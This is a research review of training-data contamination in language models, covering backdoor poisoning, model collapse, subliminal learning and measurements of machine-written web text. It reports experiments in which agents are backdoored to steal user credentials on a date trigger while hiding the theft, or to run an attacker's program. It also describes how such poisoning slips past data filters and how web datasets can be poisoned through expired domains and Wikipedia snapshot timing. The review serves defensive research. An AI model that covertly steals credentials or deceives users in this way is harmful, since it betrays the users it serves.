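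In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour in 161 fine-tuning runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that can run commands on a user's computer, to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agent also had to complete the user's task without mentioning the theft. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

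No run with fewer than 750 planted examples met this standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The proportion of planted examples didn't predict success, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training losses had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

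The clean data did affect when the agent misbehaved. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 stole credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more planted than clean examples stayed within that rate. Planting too many examples therefore makes the backdoor easier to notice.

### A harder behaviour in pretraining

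Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similar behaviour during pretraining, with a trigger meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

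The backdoor survived all three stages of clean training. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it succeeded on 10.5% even for the largest. These figures are for planted documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Planted sample conversations showing the behaviour worked much less well, succeeding on 3.2% of prompts for the largest model with the file-path trigger.

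Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data with the rare string and the largest model. In one run at each amount, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The smallest amount was 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish in every model, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether this behaviour requires a fixed count or a fixed percentage.

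A complicated trigger can also raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten separate strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach the target accuracy within 10,000 examples.

### Effects that depend on the percentage

Adding clean data does weaken some other effects of training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating some up to 256 times. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorised this material less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The models could also forget material that appeared only early in training.

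This result is hard to reconcile with the view that only counts matter, because Wei and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues in their extra runs, changed the amount of clean data at a fixed model size. One possible reason for the difference is that reciting a passage requires a model to store many specific details, while a backdoor can be a simple rule that hundreds of documents repeat. Another is that 250 documents raised perplexity so far above the threshold that a somewhat weaker attack would still have succeeded.

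General damage to a model also depends on the percentage of its training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. By this measure, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as the dataset grows.

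The evidence on false beliefs is less clear. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, biased models towards one company over a competitor, without a trigger. At a given percentage of planted text, the bias after pretraining was roughly the same in models with 65 million parameters as in models with 1.3 billion. The largest models had trained on 20 times as much data, including 20 times as much planted text. If only the amount of planted text mattered, their bias might have been stronger, but they also differed in size. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the bias in the smallest models and less than 15% in models with 709 million parameters. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable.

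### Clean data that strengthens an attack

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where an attack works only after someone adds clean data. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy fine-tuned on this mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

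The planted lists share both the task and the name Michael, so training only on them provides no basis for connecting German with the name instead of the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the hidden influence, which identifies the name as the relevant difference. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. If there are p planted examples and n clean ones, the trigger produces this fraction of the full effect:

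1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1, while a and c set the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 planted examples produce 3% of the full effect on their own. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. The fraction of the full effect can't exceed p/(p + c), however much clean data there is. This ceiling is 77% for 5,000 planted examples and 6% for 100, and it has the same form as Granziol's result for kernel regression.

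In the experiments, too, a minimum number of planted lists was necessary, about 500 with 100,000 clean ones. Clean data also eventually had the opposite effect, weakening the backdoor once batches contained less than one planted example on average. Clarke and colleagues tested this only in fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models, so nobody knows whether it happens in pretraining.

The finding is a problem for developers who check each source of data separately. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for it. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples without the prompt made up four-fifths of the training data, the figure rose to 15.7%.

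### Filtering and other defences

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so 250 is the number that must remain after a developer filters the data. Graf and colleagues estimated how many would remain by planting comments in copies of real web pages and applying the filters from an existing dataset. Of the pages whose extracted text included the comment, 5.5% passed, so an attacker would need about 4,500 such pages to end up with 250. But only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, so the filters didn't single out the planted ones.

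Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for a constant count, may therefore also be one of the easiest to filter out. False claims written in normal prose are harder to catch, and so is the prose that Hu and colleagues used.

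Testing a model on ordinary tasks does little to reveal a backdoor, because backdoored models do about as well as clean ones. Changing the user's prompt may not do much to block the attack either. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Paraphrasing the prompt reduced the attack's success only slightly, and deleting random parts of the prompt made the model less useful.

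Defence is easier with examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* found that a defender needs about as many of these examples to learn the trigger rule as the attacker needed to plant it. The labels are hard to get when the trigger is unknown.

An agent's harmful commands can also be detected before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that caught every attempt to steal credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the attempts used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others.

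None of these experiments approaches the scale of the largest commercial models. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. That is 58 times as many as were used for the largest model in the 250-document experiments. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would make up one token in 36 million. To say that they would still be enough is an extrapolation.

### Why the theorems and experiments seem to disagree

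According to the theorems, for every countable collection, some generator eventually produces only valid output despite any finite number of false examples. But in the experiments, an attack with 250 planted documents still worked however much clean data the researchers added. One obvious explanation is that training a neural network is very different from running the generators in the proofs. The learning rate had a large effect, which shows that the training method matters.

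*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on comparing a simple classifier that learns its own features with one whose features are fixed. If the poisoned fraction of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong to fool the classifier with fixed features, but only ten times as strong to fool the one that learns them. Feature learning therefore makes small attacks easier, but a smaller fraction still requires a stronger trigger, so the theory doesn't fully explain why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough as the dataset grows.

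The training method can't fully explain why the results differ. Wei and colleagues and Halder and colleagues both found that clean data weakened the effects they measured, even though they trained neural networks in broadly the same way as Souly and colleagues.

The order of the data explains part of the disagreement. Raman and Raman's second-half rule requires the later half to be clean, but Souly and colleagues scattered the planted documents throughout the data in their main experiments. When they put all the planted fine-tuning examples at the start instead, training on enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Pythia's backdoor also faded during clean training, though much more slowly.

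The most convincing explanation is that the added clean data taught the model almost nothing about what to do after the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals as planted examples. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which gave the model no reason to refuse a harmful request with the trigger. About 100 examples that directly contradicted the German-language behaviour weakened that backdoor more than tens of thousands of unrelated examples. Clarke and colleagues' results show that clean data without the trigger can even teach a model that the trigger is what matters.

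This can happen even when the trigger isn't a bizarre string. Hu and colleagues had much more success with file paths than with rare characters, although such paths are probably uncommon in web text too. Planted material can also be diluted even when little in the dataset contradicts it, as with invented biographies in a web dataset. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised such biographies less well when the dataset was larger.

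The theorems and experiments also concern different outputs. A generator in the basic game can succeed without ever producing the trigger, and most of the backdoored models would pass by that standard too. For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Halder and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since general performance recovers as the planted fraction shrinks.

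This difference doesn't fully remove the disagreement, because the version of the theorem with prompts also covers triggered output. But no experiment here came close to meeting the theorem's condition that every valid continuation of the trigger must eventually appear.

The theorem also allows an unlimited amount of data, whereas the experiments increased the clean data by a factor of 100 at most, which may reveal little about the limit. In Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama 3.1, the success rate for any fixed number of planted examples falls to zero as the dataset grows, as the theorem would suggest. But with 34 planted examples, the rate doesn't fall to 43%, half of its maximum, until the dataset contains about 10⁵¹ examples. The formula isn't reliable that far beyond the data behind it, but it shows that an attack can fade in the limit and still be unaffected by any dataset a developer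 could collect.

A more direct test would keep the planted documents fixed and add clean documents that contain the trigger followed by normal text. If the number of planted documents needed stays constant mainly because no clean documents contradict them, adding a fairly small number of these clean documents should weaken the backdoor, while adding the same number of ordinary documents should not. None of these experiments varied the number of clean documents containing the trigger.

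## Experiments that train models on other models' outputs

Training on text written by other models can damage a model even without an attacker, but developers also add such text on purpose. It has ruined models in some experiments and made them learn several times faster in others.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) divides model collapse into an early and a late stage. In the early stage, a model trained on an earlier model's output loses the rare parts of the original data. In the late stage, after more rounds of training, the models' output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

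### How refitting loses variety

Suppose a model counts how often each word occurs in its training data and writes text with the same frequencies. If a word appears once in a million words, the model will leave it out of a new million-word text about 37% of the time. When that happens, the next model trained on that text gives the word a probability of zero, so the word can never return.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it appeared in the original data. A word that appeared 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds of recursive training, while a word that appeared ten times has at least the same chance of surviving ten rounds.

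Repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples illustrates the late stage. Each model is an average and a variance calculated from 100 points, and the next model is fitted to 100 new points drawn from that curve. The points in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the centre of the curve they came from, so the standard calculation, which divides by 100, gives an expected variance of 99% of that curve's variance. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% each round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. Most runs shrink faster, and the median variance after 100 rounds is about 13% of the original. The average is higher because a few runs happen to stay wide.

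Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the expected variance but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. The average variance over all runs stays constant only because a shrinking number of runs have larger and larger variances.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of training rounds until a bell curve collapses is roughly proportional to the number of data points in each round, so collapse from random sampling alone could take a very long time with web-sized datasets. But larger samples don't remove two other errors that Shumailov and colleagues describe. A model may be unable to represent its data exactly, or its training may fail to find the best fit.

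### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its average perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then gave the model blocks of 64 tokens from the articles and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process.

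Training on generated text alone raised the later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points, though they still performed far better than the original model before fine-tuning. In another version, each round's data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. That version also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real articles may not explain the whole difference.

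Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may have made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability, so rare text is less likely to survive than with ordinary sampling.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, measured correctness and diversity separately. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check exactly. Each model generated 10,000 new expressions, and they trained the next model from scratch on a dataset that included some or all of them. They measured diversity as the average number of changes needed to turn one expression into another, relative to the expressions' length.

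| Data for each new model | Fall in diversity after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% |
| A fixed-size dataset, with new output replacing 10% of it each round | 68% |
| Equal parts from the original data and every earlier model | 30% |
| A growing dataset, with additions that are 90% generated and 10% real | 22% |

Correctness improved as diversity fell. About 20% of the first model's expressions were not true, but when each new model trained only on the previous model's output, every expression was true by round 6. By round 39, the model wrote the same expression every time.

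Training mostly amplified whatever was already common and didn't make the models better at logic. When Briesch and colleagues started with false expressions instead of true ones, the output eventually became entirely false. When they started with an equal mixture, some runs drifted towards one kind and others stayed balanced. In the runs that started with true expressions, a developer who checked only whether each output was correct would have seen steady improvement while the model lost almost all its variety.

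Model collapse differs from the failure in *Language Generation with Replay*, where false outputs can return as examples, because a model can collapse even if every output that returns is valid. Briesch and colleagues' main results come from one run for each way of building the dataset, although diversity also fell in five shorter runs.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Whether collapse continues without limit depends largely on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained either on this dataset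 alone or on all the data so far.

When new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of text. When new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger dataset alone doesn't explain this, because performance still fell, though more slowly, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate.

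They explain the difference with a series of linear regressions. Each regression supplies labels for the next round's examples, with fresh random noise added. If the new examples replace the old ones, each round adds the same amount of error, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 times the first model's. If the examples accumulate, those from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset when they arrive, and their noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is at most

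1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

times the first model's error, or about 1.64 times. A growing but purely synthetic dataset falls in between, with about five times the original error after 100 rounds, and its error has no upper limit.

Keeping the earlier data also keeps the bell curve from narrowing much. Turgeman and Tirer proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) that if the first round has 100 real points and every later round keeps all the earlier data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. This holds even if all the data added after the first round is generated.

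Accumulation doesn't always preserve variety so well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In Briesch and colleagues' experiments with logical expressions, diversity fell by about 36% over 50 rounds when the dataset grew without fresh real data, and by about 11% when a quarter of each addition was real. These experiments used a sampling setting that favours probable symbols, which may be one reason diversity fell even though the old data was kept.

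### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model keeps improving with more data when a fixed share of that data is synthetic. In their theory, even a 1% share eventually stops the improvement.

Suppose real labels are twice the input and synthetic labels are three times the input. If 1% of the data is synthetic, a linear regression with unlimited data learns to multiply by 2.01. More data in the same proportions won't bring that multiplier closer to 2. In general, if the inputs have the same distribution in both sources and the synthetic share is p, the squared error can't fall below p² times that of a model trained only on synthetic data.

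"Strong" means that this error persists, though it may be very small. A 1% synthetic share leaves one ten-thousandth of the squared error from purely synthetic training, and a 10% share leaves one hundredth. If the random noise in the labels has the same variance as the disagreement between the two sources, a 1% share doesn't become the main source of error until there are about 10,000 examples per parameter. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, gives 0.1% as the share that can halt improvement. None of these percentages is a threshold, because in this theory any fixed share above zero leaves some error.

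Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. Their theory predicts that this trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, although the extra error never disappears completely. They report that experiments with small language and image models support the theory.

This is compatible with the benefits of accumulation. After 100 rounds in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the dataset is 100 times its original size, but the error is 1.63 times the first model's. If all those examples were real, the error would be about a hundredth of the first model's. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the extra data don't reduce it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues also use it when adding data no longer helps.

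In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, the synthetic data comes from a fixed source whose mistakes never change, while Turgeman and Tirer study a generator that improves along with its data. Each round adds a batch of generated and new real points, and the next model treats them all alike. Any fixed share of real points, however small, is then enough for the fitted bell curve to converge to the true one.

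The share of real data can even tend to zero, as long as it does so slowly. For each batch, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the fraction of real points by the batch's share of the dataset so far. The curve converges if and only if these products sum to infinity. With batches of equal size, a real fraction of 1/ln t in round t is enough, or about 7% in the millionth round. A fraction of 1/√t, or 0.1% in that round, falls too quickly.

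Convergence may still be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error in the curve's centre, just as it would with only real data. If 90% is generated, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, and if 99% is generated, about 10¹⁵ times as many. Detecting and removing generated data can therefore be valuable even when convergence doesn't require it.

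The bell-curve example also leaves out systematic mistakes, because its model can represent the true distribution exactly. A language model that keeps repeating a particular falsehood is closer to the fixed source that Dohmatob and colleagues studied. Even a faulty source can sometimes be useful. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that synthetic data may help a model by reducing its systematic error, or bias.

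### Deliberate use of synthetic text

Synthetic text can be very useful in pretraining when it is mixed with ordinary text in the right proportion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, compared more than 1,000 language models. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary text. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text, especially when they had little data.

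These models trained on synthetic text that a model had produced by rephrasing real documents, so the text could retain the documents' facts and some of their variety. Collapse experiments instead use a closed loop, in which a model must repeatedly reproduce the whole distribution from what it has learned. Rephrasing worked for one round, but that doesn't show that ten rounds would be safe.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) always mixes synthetic text with the original data, which avoids the conditions for collapse. It finds no consistent advantage in using larger models to rewrite text, which agrees with Meta's finding that models above about 8 billion parameters don't necessarily produce better training text.

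*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best share of rewritten text increases as training scales up, and that it differs between mathematics, code, question answering and general web text. If rewritten text behaved mainly like a fixed source of errors, the best share should eventually shrink, because those errors matter more as other errors fall. So either good rewrites contain few systematic errors, or the experiments are still too small for such errors to dominate.

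### Learning from a weaker model

Besides the work of Briesch and colleagues, Raman and Raman cite weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The OpenAI team fine-tuned strong models on the answers of weaker ones, mistakes included, and the strong models usually outperformed the weaker ones. With a training method that let the strong model keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

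This is possible because the student has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Suppose a weak model mislabels 20% of questions at random. About 80% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still correct, so a student that finds the general pattern can get nearly all of them right. But if the weak model mislabels every question of one recognisable type, the student can learn that mistake as part of the task.

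The percentage of wrong labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the student will learn. A few consistent errors can do more harm than many scattered ones, much as 250 planted documents with the same trigger can create a backdoor. Burns and colleagues also found that simple fine-tuning on weaker models' labels left the strong models well short of what they could achieve with correct labels.

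### Traits in apparently unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The set-up resembles the one in which Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to make a model answer in German.

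According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model from Google. The effect doesn't appear in every experiment, and it can weaken or vanish when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) changes. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

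The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. This may be because training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which also transfers other behaviour that depends on those parameters. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the teacher responds to a broad range of requests, so using a different model for the student is not a complete defence.

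Follow-up experiments have changed the models directly to see what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends on details of the parameters and not on any hidden meaning in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe also gave teachers a trait by adjusting the models' internal activity instead of writing a prompt. Training on the resulting data produced parameter updates that were correlated with the original adjustment, so developers might be able to use such updates to check a dataset.

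A student can also acquire traits other than the one researchers gave the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher trait raised the probability of many possible answers, and found that related traits often became more likely too. Testing only for the original trait could miss these changes.

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) suggests that more data may also strengthen the signal instead of diluting it. It notes that an ordinary teacher's number sequences can shift a student's answers too, so researchers need to compare the results with those from a teacher that hasn't been given the trait.

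### Unsafe behaviour and backdoors

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents whose teachers had unsafe tendencies. The researchers filtered the teachers' records of completed tasks to remove visible signs of the unsafe behaviour, then trained students on what was left. Some students still acquired the unsafe behaviour.

In the filtered records, the teachers' plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the base model, and used about one tool per task instead of three or four. This difference in style can't explain the transfer, because control teachers wrote in the same style and their students stayed close to normal behaviour in tasks with several steps. Simple imitation can't explain it either. The actions in the filtered records were less consequential than the base model's, so a student that copied them should have become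 more cautious.

Another possibility is that the filter created a signal. If an unsafe teacher fails the filter more often on some kinds of task, the mix of surviving tasks could carry information about the teacher even though every surviving record is harmless. The evidence for this is weak. With larger models, the behaviour still spread even though the filter kept most of the data, so the effect doesn't require heavy filtering.

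Backdoors can pass from teacher to student too, although the evidence so far comes from less subtle data. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger, and included triggered requests in the students' training data. Students from the Qwen family that trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of the time when the trigger appeared. The rate rose to 95% when they also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. With the same prompts but no teacher, the refusal rate was about 10%. Students from the Llama family gave different results.

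The Qwen result may be partly because the teacher's text is easy to learn. Students fitted it much more closely than they fitted human-written responses, which may have left them more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. *Inherited or Learned?* suggests testing this by rewriting the human responses in the teacher's style. Because the training data contained the trigger, the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive a filter that removed every triggered request.

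### When valid examples change a model

Each number sequence in a typical subliminal-learning experiment is a valid answer to the request that produced it. In the formal game, the dataset would therefore contain no false examples, so removing false examples can't solve the problem.

The information can instead lie in how often different valid examples appear. Suppose a teacher's trait makes 11% of its numbers end in 7, instead of the usual 10%. A list of ten numbers would contain 1.1 such numbers on average instead of 1, so every list would pass inspection. But in a whole dataset of 5,000 lists, about 5,500 numbers would end in 7 instead of 5,000, a difference more than seven times as large as typical random variation.

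The generators in the formal game mostly don't use such frequencies, and a set of valid numbers doesn't affect how they answer a question about animals. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce both the numbers and the answers, so an update that makes the numbers more likely can also change the answers.

The change in the student may not count as an error either. "Cat" is a valid answer to a question about a favourite animal, and remains valid if a model gives it 60% of the time instead of 10%. A theory of this kind of contamination would have to compare how often a model gives each answer, and account for what the model was like before it was trained on the data.

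## Measurements of contamination in real training data

A generator can succeed on every countable collection only if the noise rate falls to zero. Whether real training data could meet this condition depends on how much of it is false and how that share changes as developers collect more. Researchers seldom measure this noise rate directly. They usually measure something easier, such as the share of web pages that models wrote or the share of a dataset that an attacker could alter.

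### How much of the web models have written

Many large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages about once a month. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of its snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

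The estimate depends on correcting a detector's mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran the detector on pages from before 2022, when models had written very little of the web, and treated almost every flag as a false alarm. On English pages, the false-alarm rate was 4.5%. In tests on English text known to come from models, the detector caught about 72.5%. Suppose it flags 25% of a set of English pages. If p is the true share, then

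0.725p + 0.045(1 − p) = 0.25

and p is about 30%. Their full statistical model works on the same principle but allows the error rates to vary with language, page length and type of site.

The correction is less reliable for other pages. A quarter of all pages mix English with another language, and the false-alarm rate on these was 28.5%, higher than the estimated share of machine-written pages (20.2%). The detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test covered. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector on pages containing English, but it did hardly better than chance on web pages, so the result depends mostly on the first. Their uncertainty range, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow because their model doesn't account for the similarity between pages from the same site.

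Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and main detector but got a much lower figure. They flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for machine-written pages that the detector missed, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Pew Research Center reports a false-alarm rate of about 1% for the study. At that rate, the detector would have to miss about 72% of machine-written pages for both figures to be right. The two teams also used different score thresholds to flag pages, extracted the text differently and treated short pages differently. A commercial detector gave Bestvater and colleagues similar totals, but it comes from the same company as the free one, and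 Visokay and colleagues found that successive versions of the company's detectors tend to miss the same texts. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, the true share of English pages that are machine-written could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also found about 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), for English pages that the Internet Archive first saved in the first half of 2025. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, puts the share at about half in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, with little change since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and list-style posts, and people may use models more for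 these than for other pages. The sample contained 55,400 of them, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

The share of all web pages written by models can grow rapidly even after their share of new articles levels off. If models wrote half of all new pages from now on, their share of all pages would keep rising towards half as new pages accumulated.

A developer's choice of sites also matters. Visokay and colleagues estimate the model-written share at 27.5% for the least-linked sites, 11.6% for the most-linked ones and about 6% for American government and university addresses. The date of collection matters even more. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a public training set of three trillion tokens whose web pages come from snapshots up to early 2023. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that models had written only about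 2% of pages at the start of that year, so Dolma probably contains little model-written text. A dataset built from 2026 snapshots would contain far more before filtering, but these surveys didn't measure how much remains afterward.

### Machine-written text and false text

A model-written page is a false example only if it lies outside the target language. If the target is the set of true statements, an accurate page by a model is valid, while a mistaken page by a person is a false example. If the target is well-formed English, both are valid. A dataset's noise rate therefore depends on what the generator is meant to produce.

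Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as models wrote more of it. They used a model to pick out up to five factual claims per page and had people check them. Months with more machine-written text did not have significantly more false claims, but the test was small enough that it could easily have missed a rise of several percentage points in the error rate. Fifty people checked five articles each, with some overlap, which comes to an average of fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months.

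They did find a loss of variety. By a standard measure, machine-written pages were about 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were. This resembles the early stage of model collapse more than an increase in false examples.

Even if models write a large share of the pages, the noise rate may change only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of human-written pages and 10% of model-written pages are false. If models go from writing none of the pages to writing a quarter of them, the noise rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. If models and people are equally accurate, the noise rate doesn't change.

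### How much an attacker could alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get material into a dataset. The first exploits datasets that are lists of links, where each user downloads the linked content separately. When the owner of a linked site lets its address expire, anyone can buy the address and put something else there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten image datasets studied.

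Six of those datasets have since adopted checks that reveal whether a file has changed. Common Crawl is less exposed because it stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can't alter an old snapshot, though they can still add text to the next one.

The second attack is on Wikipedia. Editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but Wikipedia's regular snapshots copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can change an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the false version even after an editor corrects the live page.

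Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They report that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, and multiply the two figures to conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data.

The 0.27% figure appears to be a mistake. The original OLMo models trained on Dolma, and Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14% of the dataset, and 6.5% of it is only about 0.009%. (A later OLMo model used its Wikipedia text twice, which raised Wikipedia's share to about 0.4%.)

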